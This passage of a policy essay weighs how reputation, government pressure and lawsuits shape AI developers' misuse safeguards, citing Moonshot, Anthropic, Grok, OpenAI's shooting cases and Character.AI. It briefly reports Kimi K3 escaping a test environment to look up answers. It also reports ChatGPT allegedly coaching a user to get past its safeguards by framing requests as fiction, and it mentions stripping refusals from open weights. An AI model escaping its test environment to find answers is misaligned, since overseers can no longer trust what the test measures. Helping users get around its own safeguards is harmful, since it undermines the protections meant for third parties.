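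Brookings' alternative is modeled on the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which pursues companies for unfair or deceptive practices. These can include breaking promises about data security. NHTSA would require each carmaker to submit a detailed security plan. It would publish the parts that would not help an attacker, pay independent hackers to test whether the cars lived up to the plan, and use its recall powers against those that did not. Carmakers would then compete to offer the better plan. Brookings adds that driverless cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year, so a rule that delayed them might kill more people than hackers would.

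Published plans and independent tests would ease the lemons problem, because buyers who could compare test results might reward the better carmaker. But a company could promise little, and only competition for buyers would push it to promise more. That competition is weakest where a hack would hurt strangers rather than the buyer. The proposal also relies on recalls, but it is still unsettled whether a security weakness counts as a safety defect. A broken promise would be even harder to fit into that definition, so Congress would probably have to change the law, and it has let three bills on car hacking lapse.

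R155 could usefully borrow the proposal for independent testing, since the regulation allows an approval authority to test a car in collaboration with the company that made it. Hackers paid by the regulator would have no reason to go easy on the car, and the regulator would learn immediately what they found.

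## What AI developers have done about misuse without being forced

Until 2022 carmakers had only non-binding guidance on hacking, and AI developers have mostly been in the same position on misuse. Several AI developers still gave up sales, time or performance in 2026 to make their models harder to misuse, while others did very little. Reputation and liability could explain some of these steps, but so could government requests, the expectation of regulation, and staff who care about the harm.

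### A model trained to be worse at hacking

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that publishes the weights of its strongest models. On 23 October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyber-related material from the training data, as Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It also removed such material from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which a model must find and exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

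| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| V4.1-Flash, from the rival Chinese developer DeepSeek | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the model's success rate by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, K3. The released model fails twice as often as the unreleased version but still succeeds more than twice as often as K3.

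Moonshot said that it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and the scores fit that aim closely. K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's open model without the cuts, but is slightly worse with them. The release therefore gives criminals little that they could not already get from DeepSeek, though it does not reduce what they can already do.

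The restraint probably did Moonshot little commercial harm. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so Moonshot could still compete for programmers' business. The method also suits an open-weight developer because, unlike a filter, it still works after people download the model. To restore the missing skill, someone has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

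Liability is an unlikely cause, because a victim in another country would have to show that an anonymous criminal had used a free copy of this model, and then collect from a company in Beijing. Governments and bad publicity are more likely causes. On 23 July the British and American government testing bodies reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. That month the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 drew criticism for escaping a test environment to look up the answers online. Only a week before the release, China proposed export controls on AI that generates malware, which was too late to affect a model Moonshot had already trained, unless the company knew about the proposal in advance.

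### What Anthropic held back

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models after finding that its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has no fixed end and is separate from the six-week delay announced in the same essay. That delay applies to training the next model, as Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, though Johnson treats the release pause as part of it.

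Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building models to work on security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. These steps must have cost it money, but it has not published a figure. Its existing models stayed on sale, including two released three weeks earlier.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests why such steps spread. Many recruits join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. If he is right, competition for staff is the most promising source of reputational pressure against misuse, because staff may care about strangers whom customers have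 no reason to protect.

The evidence for this effect is one executive's impression, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the effect plausible but worries that applicants who want to fit in will mislead the other employers by praising a practice they hardly care about. The pressure is also weak on any developer that does not compete for the same recruits.

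Amodei does not think voluntary effort is enough. He wants a law that would keep each newly trained frontier model out of research on more capable AI for at least 60 days, while Anthropic has set itself a period of 14 days. A company that holds back alone while its rivals carry on does less than it thinks every company should have to do. He also doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety, and wants regulation as well. These rules would require Anthropic to do much more than it does now, so his support for them does not look like a market leader's attempt to burden smaller rivals.

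Government pressure could also explain the pause. Earlier in the year the US government had directed Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the first version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, and opened it to the public on 9 July. By November Anthropic had good reason to expect officials to step in if it released a dangerous model. The company denies that any incident prompted the training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But both decisions followed a summer in which several companies' models had broken into real systems during tests, and a midterm election in which many voters had turned against AI.

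The same difficulty arises with a step Anthropic and OpenAI took together. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They gave up the scientific credit that publishing would have brought. But they had reported the weaknesses to the US government at once and consulted it closely on what to disclose. They also rely on this cryptography themselves, and are hurrying to replace it in their own systems by the middle of 2027. Self-interest and the government's wishes would probably have been enough to make them do this, even without any fear of bad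 publicity.

### How far apart the firms are

If reputation worked on the whole industry, the worst developers should be catching up. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks experts to grade leading developers on the US college scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. The 2025 column below comes from its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has the latest results, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leaders' scores.

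| Developer | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (last of nine) |

The three leaders improved a little. Anthropic gained only 0.02 in a year when its models became far more capable. Meta, which had scored 1.06 in 2025, rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. According to the theory, wealthy, prominent developers should do more against misuse than small ones. This holds for the top three, but xAI, one of the best-funded and most talked-about developers, received the same grade as DeepSeek.

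These grades are only a rough guide to misuse, because the index also covers corporate governance, openness and plans for controlling far more powerful AI, and companies that publish more can score higher. eWeek notes that the scores do not certify how safely any model behaves in use. Still, the grades suggest that public ranking alone has not shamed the lowest-scoring developers into changing.

Mistral is an awkward case for supporters of regulation because it is a European company, and the EU has regulated AI more than most governments have. But Mistral is much smaller than the leading American companies, and a company-wide grade cannot show what it would have done without the EU's rules.

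Companies' promises have been less reliable than the acts described above. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic paused anyway four months later. Rivals and investors therefore learn little from a company's pledges about what it will do in a crisis, and the company can revise a pledge just when keeping it would be expensive.

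Liability might give voluntary steps more force than this. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts can already hold a developer to good practice that no law requires. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat careless for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, once one developer shows that a cheap filter works, a court could ask why the others left it out. The ruling helps answer the worry that doing little looks reasonable when a whole industry does little. But a plaintiff could also quote a developer's own safety pledges against it, which may be one reason companies have made those pledges vaguer. No court has yet applied the tugboat reasoning to the misuse of a frontier model, so any effect on developers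 so far can only have come through their lawyers' advice.

### Closed and open models

The most careful public test of an open-weight model's safeguards is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, had to accept the assessment in July. In one exercise, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines through a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

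| Result | Kimi K3 (open) | Most capable US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Networks fully taken over, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code the attacker likes, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

The closed models look more dangerous in this table because the testers switched off their safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the models' full capabilities. Kimi K3 was tested with its normal safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal in July could therefore choose between a stronger model that would often refuse him and a weaker one that would not. The testers warn that the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so one success in ten is little evidence of how well the attack would work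 against a well-guarded company.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in an earlier analysis, the British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If so, a filter on a closed model keeps a given hacking ability away from criminals for about half a year, until an open model can do the same thing without a filter. Software companies can use that time to find and repair their own flaws with the closed model. But the short delay makes the closed developer's safeguard less valuable to society, and it means that the pressure on the least careful capable developer matters most.

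Some developers of open models may also be copying abilities from closed ones. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable, a technique called distillation. K3's results in the government test are consistent with this but do not prove it. If he is right, Anthropic paid to develop the ability and the filter, and Moonshot released the ability without the filter.

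Even when open-weight developers train their models to refuse, anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Researchers call this abliteration, and *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse in the journal of West Point's counterterrorism centre, is partly about models altered in this way. The British institute warns more broadly that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Moonshot responds that open models also help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That benefit is real, but a model can provide it while refusing to attack other people's systems.

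### Grok and the undressed photographs

The closest AI equivalent of the Jeep story, in which publicity led to a remedy, began on the social network X. Elon Musk's company xAI, which owns X, had built its chatbot Grok into the network. Any user could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly under its name. In late December 2025, X added a button for editing any posted picture. Users began asking Grok in enormous numbers to edit pictures of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing.

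The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not look at users' prompts, so nobody knows how many of the people pictured had consented. If only a tenth of the images were abusive, there would still be about 300,000 of them.

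Reputational pressure should have worked unusually well here. The victims were mostly third parties who had not asked Grok for anything, but the harm was public and had xAI's name attached, so nobody had to trace it to its source.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The news site 404 Media reports that Grok will undress women in photographs on request |
| August 2025 | The Verge reports that xAI's new video generator made topless clips of Taylor Swift unprompted |
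| Late December 2025 | X adds the editing button |
| 2 January 2026 | Reuters documents the flood of images. India's government gives X 72 hours to act, and French ministers alert prosecutors |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, says it has contacted X urgently |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to preserve its documents about Grok |
| **9 January** | **X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers** |
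| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| **14 January** | **X stops Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing.** California's attorney general had announced an investigation the same day |
| 15 January | Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sues xAI over images of her |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

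The lawsuit came a day after the second change, so no filed claim for damages could have forced that change, although xAI's lawyers must have expected some. Press reports and the first government demands came before both changes, and India's demand arrived on the same day as the Reuters story. The dates alone therefore can't separate the effect of public disgust from that of a 72-hour deadline.

As the table shows, two well-known outlets reported much the same abuse in May and August 2025, without any government setting a deadline, and Grok could still be used for it in December. In January governments also put pressure on the company, and it changed course within two weeks. This is only weak evidence that publicity needed official backing, because the January scandal was also far larger, and public anger on that scale might have been enough by itself.

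The company first blamed users. On 3 January X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Six days later it restricted the tool to paying users. That makes abusers easier to identify, because X holds their payment details, but the British prime minister's office complained that the change turned making unlawful images into a premium service. People could also still use Grok's separate app for free.

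The January 14 change did not fully work either. Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, told it in many cases that the person had not agreed, and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the days after the announcement and 29 of 43 in late January. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused the same or nearly the same requests. The samples are small and the reporters chose the wording, but a safeguard that still failed in two-thirds of the late January tests is poor, and the other chatbots' refusals show that a better one was possible.

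The scandal does not seem to have cost xAI much. On 6 January, in the middle of it, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion, though investors had probably agreed to most of that before the new year. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February and went public in June. By July, half a year after the worst publicity any AI developer had received over misuse, xAI's standing among experts had fallen, and its overall grade in the Safety Index was lower than it had been the summer before. That fall does not seem to have frightened investors.

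On 14 January, X said that its image generator would block pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where they are illegal. This limit applied to generating images, not to editing posted photographs. It is better evidence than any of the dates, because the firm, the product and the scandal were the same everywhere. Differences in law can therefore explain why users in only some countries got the safeguard, while differences in reputation cannot. X had already built the block, and switching it on elsewhere would have cost almost nothing beyond the use it prevented. Hyundai and Kia made much the same choice over immobilisers.

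### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Observing firms' behaviour cannot isolate the effect of reputation, because the same event usually brings press coverage, government attention, staff concern and legal threats at once. It is more informative to compare one firm's responses across countries, as with Grok, or across kinds of misuse. Everybody can see sexualised images on a public network, but a fraudster's letters or a hacker's code reach only their victims, who seldom learn which model produced them. A developer that works much harder against visible misuse than the harm justifies is probably protecting its reputation. One that works as hard against hidden misuse has some other motive, such as the conscience of its staff.

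An experiment could go further and test whether publicity makes companies more likely to repair weaknesses in their safeguards. Government testers and academics regularly find such weaknesses. They could publish a random half, naming the company but not the method, and report the other half only to the company. After 60 days, they would test everything again. Suppose they had 80 weaknesses, and companies repaired 60% of the published ones and 30% of the private ones. The 30-point difference would have a standard error of about 11 points, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The true uncertainty would be larger, because weaknesses at the same company are not independent.

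Companies might repair privately reported flaws because they feared later publication, as Fiat Chrysler seems to have done once it knew that Miller and Valasek would speak at a conference. To rule this out, the testers would have to promise never to publish the flaws, which they could do in good conscience only for minor weaknesses. The results might then not apply to dangerous ones.

The best evidence of why AI developers act against misuse would be a record of what people inside the company knew, when they knew it and why they acted. Prosecutors obtained such a record from Toyota only after people had died. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, "employee-like access", according to Johnson. If the evaluators' terms let them publish how Anthropic decided when to end its release pause, outsiders could see whether better filters or stronger competition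 led to the decision.

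## Lawsuits against AI developers, jury experiments and insurance

Lawsuits have begun to force OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to release that kind of record, although here too only after people had died. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with the teenager who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI owes the victims anything.

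Litigation over misuse is narrower than the number of lawsuits suggests. In September, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reported more than 50 that blame ChatGPT for psychological harm, injury or death. People at the Tumbler Ridge school had filed 30 of them that week, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total over the shooting there at 37. Many of the others concern harm to users themselves, including suicide, so the victim was a customer, as in most cases about defective cars.

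### Two shootings

A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people. Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with the shooting, has pleaded not guilty. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI the next month. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports her allegations that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built it to alert someone when police might need to investigate. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed a second suit in August.

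In Tumbler Ridge, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself on 10 February 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that it had closed her account in June 2025 because of what she wrote there, and that she opened another. The plaintiffs allege that an automated system flagged her account that June for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders overruled it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). They say Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, says that Lehane had no part in it and denies that the people who make such decisions fail to prioritise safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

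The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI treated deaths as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand". Nobody has proved this. If the plaintiffs did, it would resemble Toyota's concealment, because reporting a customer to the police also reveals that the customer was using the company's product.

British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in September and would spend any damages on Tumbler Ridge, including on a new school. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province had asked for the shooter's chat records and OpenAI had refused. OpenAI is also asking a Canadian court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

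The order of 3 December overcomes some of this resistance. According to the Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had opposed release by citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and an American statute that protects electronic communications. The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the statute applies to ChatGPT. The records are due to be released on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives, which could help somebody else misuse the information.

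Some of the content has already leaked. The magazine Mother Jones reported, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get past its safeguards by calling her scenarios fictional, and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made. If the released logs confirm this, they will show which model gave the advice and when. Victims of AI-assisted fraud almost never have such evidence. This is probably why the first big misuse cases concern shootings, even though fraud is far more common.

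### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The plaintiffs in both cases say that OpenAI owed a duty of care to the people its users shot. Bakari Sellers, a lawyer for Chabba's family, called it "the duty owed to the American public", according to News From The States. In the Florida case, OpenAI replies that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

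Much depends on what the plaintiffs say OpenAI did wrong. If they say it should have called the police, American courts usually look for a special relationship. In the best-known example, *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. ChatGPT is not a therapist, but people confide in it, and the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's staff read what Van Rootselaar had written. If the plaintiffs say OpenAI was wrong to sell a product that helps people plan killings, the claim concerns the company's own conduct and needs no special relationship. The Ninth Circuit reasoned this way when it let cities sue Hyundai and Kia. The Californian court must follow the Ninth Circuit's precedents, but the Hyundai ruling is not one.

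The two cases differ in how foreseeable the harm was. Joshi alleges, in a complaint quoted by CyberScoop, that Ikner's questions, taken together, gave reason to think he had a plan. OpenAI says it could not have known what he intended, which is a reasonable argument because asking when a building is busy is ordinary. The argument is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case if the company's own reviewers saw the danger and said so.

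It is hard for OpenAI to decide which users to report. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. An automated filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others, which is 5,000 people. If the company reported everyone flagged, only one report in 57 would be genuine, and the police would be questioning thousands of innocent people, such as novelists and angry teenagers. But if human reviewers then dismissed 95% of the false alarms and none of the real cases, 250 false alarms would remain, and about one report in four would be genuine, which is enough that police would want to see them. A court could therefore excuse a developer that does not report every automated flag and still find it careless for ignoring its reviewers.

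Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. British Columbia argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, could have prevented the killings. To succeed, it must show that a call would more likely than not have done so. If there was a 70% chance that the police would have acted on a call, and a 60% chance that acting would have stopped the attacker, the chance that a call would have prevented the killings is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and the claim fails. OpenAI has not conceded any of this. When it asked to move the cases to British Columbia, it said that they involve local police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. People in any of those areas might also have prevented the attack. A different argument, that ChatGPT's answers made the attack deadlier, would not depend on what the police would have done. It should be possible to judge the strength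 of that argument from the unsealed logs.

The plaintiffs also call ChatGPT a product, which would let them argue that its design was defective. OpenAI compares chatbots with books, which weighs against treating ChatGPT as a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to readers who had eaten poisonous mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product.

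That comparison is central to OpenAI's free speech defence. The company argues that "conversations with AI" deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). In the Florida case, Joshi answers that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

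Only one of these cases has produced a ruling on speech, and it involved a different company, Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to invented characters. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024, sued the company. It replied, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that the First Amendment protects even "speech allegedly resulting in suicide". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss the case on that ground, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. She also let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The ruling does not bind other courts, and a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

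*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed by the civil liberties group FIRE, treats civil liability, like government regulation, as a possible threat to free speech. This concern is serious because a company afraid of damages might make its chatbot refuse to discuss violence at all, even with historians and crime writers.

OpenAI has a stronger free speech defence for what ChatGPT said than for its own failure to call the police, since a company does not express anything by staying silent about a customer. But a claim over that failure requires a duty to warn, which is harder to establish than a duty covering ChatGPT's answers.

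*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of motions in which OpenAI first asked for the cases to be moved to Canada, arguing that most witnesses and records are there. In a Canadian court OpenAI would have no First Amendment defence, but it would risk much less money. Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, and the cap is now roughly half a million Canadian dollars. Liability deters a company less if it can move cases to a court that awards lower damages.

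### State attorneys general

State governments can avoid some of these obstacles. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that it assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. A state can claim that a company misled consumers without showing that the company owed a duty to a murder victim. Prosecutors used the same approach against Toyota, whose criminal penalty was for deceiving the public, not for the crashes.

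Florida also wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If a judge granted the order, one state court would in effect be regulating how a frontier developer works. The suits mostly concern what a company says about its product, so they would be less effective against a developer that made no promises about its product.

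### How jurors might divide the blame

If one of these cases reaches trial, a jury may have to divide the blame among the developer, the user and even the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people do this. They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and had each read two of four short stories about harm involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a dangerous diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files.

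The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that made and deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Finally, the researchers taught them randomly chosen rules for turning the percentages into money and let them revise their answers while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

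In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one story. When they had to move that blame elsewhere, they shifted some of it to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). On a stricter measure, which counts only answers that gave the victim or the user more than a proportional share, the figure was 26 of 95 (27%). One participant, for example, first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI as an option, this participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%. A company may therefore benefit when jurors treat its AI as a separate culprit, though most first-round answers did not blame the AI at all.

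The fake kidnapping scenario comes closest to misuse. A fan used several tools to clone an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one of the recordings to trick her husband out of $100,000. Nobody could tell which tool had made that recording, and only one of the tools was the defendant's AI. In one group of 52 answers, 44 (85%) assigned the company no fault. Participants were told that no evidence tied the company's tool to the fraud, so this result mostly shows that they followed the facts. It also matches what the theory predicts for a developer whose model is one of several possible sources.

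How a jury divides blame matters less to the victim if one defendant can be made to pay the others' shares. Suppose a jury awards $10 million and puts 90% of the fault on a dead gunman and 10% on an AI developer. Under proportionate liability, the developer pays $1 million. Under joint and several liability, it may have to pay all $10 million, because the gunman left no money. Critics of this rule worry that jurors would find a blameless rich company slightly at fault so that the victim gets paid. The last round tested whether jurors do this, and also tested rules that deny damages to a victim who shares the blame.

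| Rule explained to the jurors | Change in answers favouring the victim, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A company with any fault may have to pay the user's share too | +0.6 | −6.4 to 7.5 |
| The same, but only if the company has at least 51% of the fault | +6.8 | −1.3 to 14.9 |
| A victim with any fault gets nothing | +2.2 | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| A victim with at least 50% of the fault gets nothing | +4.7 | −3.0 to 12.5 |

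None of the four changes is distinguishable from chance on its own, but pooled they come to 3.9 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.6. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could safely apply joint and several liability to careless AI companies and users. Their results are consistent with this, but cannot rule out a shift of nearly 15 points under the 51% rule. The few participants who crossed a threshold tended to give new factual reasons and did not mention the money, so a judge would have trouble catching a juror who distorted the facts.

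The experiment cannot show what a jury would do in the Tumbler Ridge case. The harm in all four stories was unintentional, and jurors would probably put much more of the blame on a murderer. Each participant read one paragraph, heard no lawyers or witnesses, and did not deliberate with other jurors. Participants also did not know how rich the company was, while real jurors will have heard of OpenAI. The main finding also differs from that of an earlier study that Nguyen and colleagues review, in which people expected developers to pay more than users for harm that machines had caused.

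### Character.AI runs out of money

A jury's award is worth only what the defendant can pay. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, Character.AI (2026) announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform, subject to the court's approval. The bid is about 3% of the old valuation and, at the $12.5 million a life used earlier for airliners, would compensate for fewer than three deaths. The victims' families would also have to share the money with the company's other creditors.

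This is the judgment-proof problem in practice. The case adds a point to the precaution model, which is that the assets that count are those left when claims fall due. A start-up may be worth a billion dollars when it decides how much to spend on protecting children, and almost nothing when a court rules. Most of that billion reflected investors' hopes of future profit, which the firm cannot use to pay a victim. The same is true of much of OpenAI's far larger valuation, though OpenAI could lose most of it and still pay a claim that would ruin Character.AI.

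In a bankruptcy sale of this kind, the buyer usually takes the business without the seller's debts. Character.AI says the service will keep running and that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer. The product can therefore stay in use while liability for it stays with the bankrupt seller. Forty-two state attorneys general intervened here as well, objecting to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

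The case is an incomplete test of the theory. It does not show that the company neglected safety because it expected to escape liability through bankruptcy, or that the lawsuits ruined it, since chatbot companies can fail for many commercial reasons. Victims may also be able to collect from other sources, such as insurance. Setzer's mother also sued Google, which could pay any plausible award. If a court held both companies jointly liable, she could collect the full award from Google even if Character.AI could not pay. If courts are willing to hold rich companies responsible in this way, those companies have a reason to check how their small partners behave.

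### Strict liability for software in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products released from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts have not settled whether software is one. Under the directive, claimants must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. Companies liable for the same damage may each have to pay all of it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link, which eases the burden that makes American claims so hard.

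Under the directive, a company's liability also does not shrink because a third party's act contributed to the damage, for instance when a hacker exploits a security flaw. This helps people harmed through such flaws, but victims of misuse have a harder case because the product did what its user wanted. They would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to have safeguards against that use, and no court has ruled on that.

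Even a victim who wins that argument may be outside the directive, because it compensates only certain kinds of damage to individuals.

| Victim of AI misuse | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A person injured in an attack that a chatbot helped to plan | Yes, if the missing safeguard counts as a defect |
| A person whose private files are destroyed by AI-written malware | Yes, on the same condition |
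| A pensioner tricked into transferring savings | No, because it does not cover purely financial loss |
| A company whose network a criminal shuts down | No, because only individuals can claim |

Fraud and attacks on companies are the best-documented forms of AI misuse, so the directive leaves out most of the documented harm. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear whether this exclusion would protect a company like Moonshot, which gives away its model weights but sells services built on the same model. The directive also does not treat information as a product, so a developer could argue that harmful advice is information the chatbot merely delivered, much as OpenAI compares ChatGPT with a book.

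### Whether the law needs to be stronger

Legal scholars disagree about how much the law should change. Van der Merwe and colleagues think American negligence law already exposes developers to considerable liability. They see advantages in leaving the details to courts, because a court can judge each case by the technology of the time and lobbyists would have to influence many courts instead of one agency. Obeying regulations usually does not excuse a company that was careless in other ways, so liability can push a firm to do more than regulations require.

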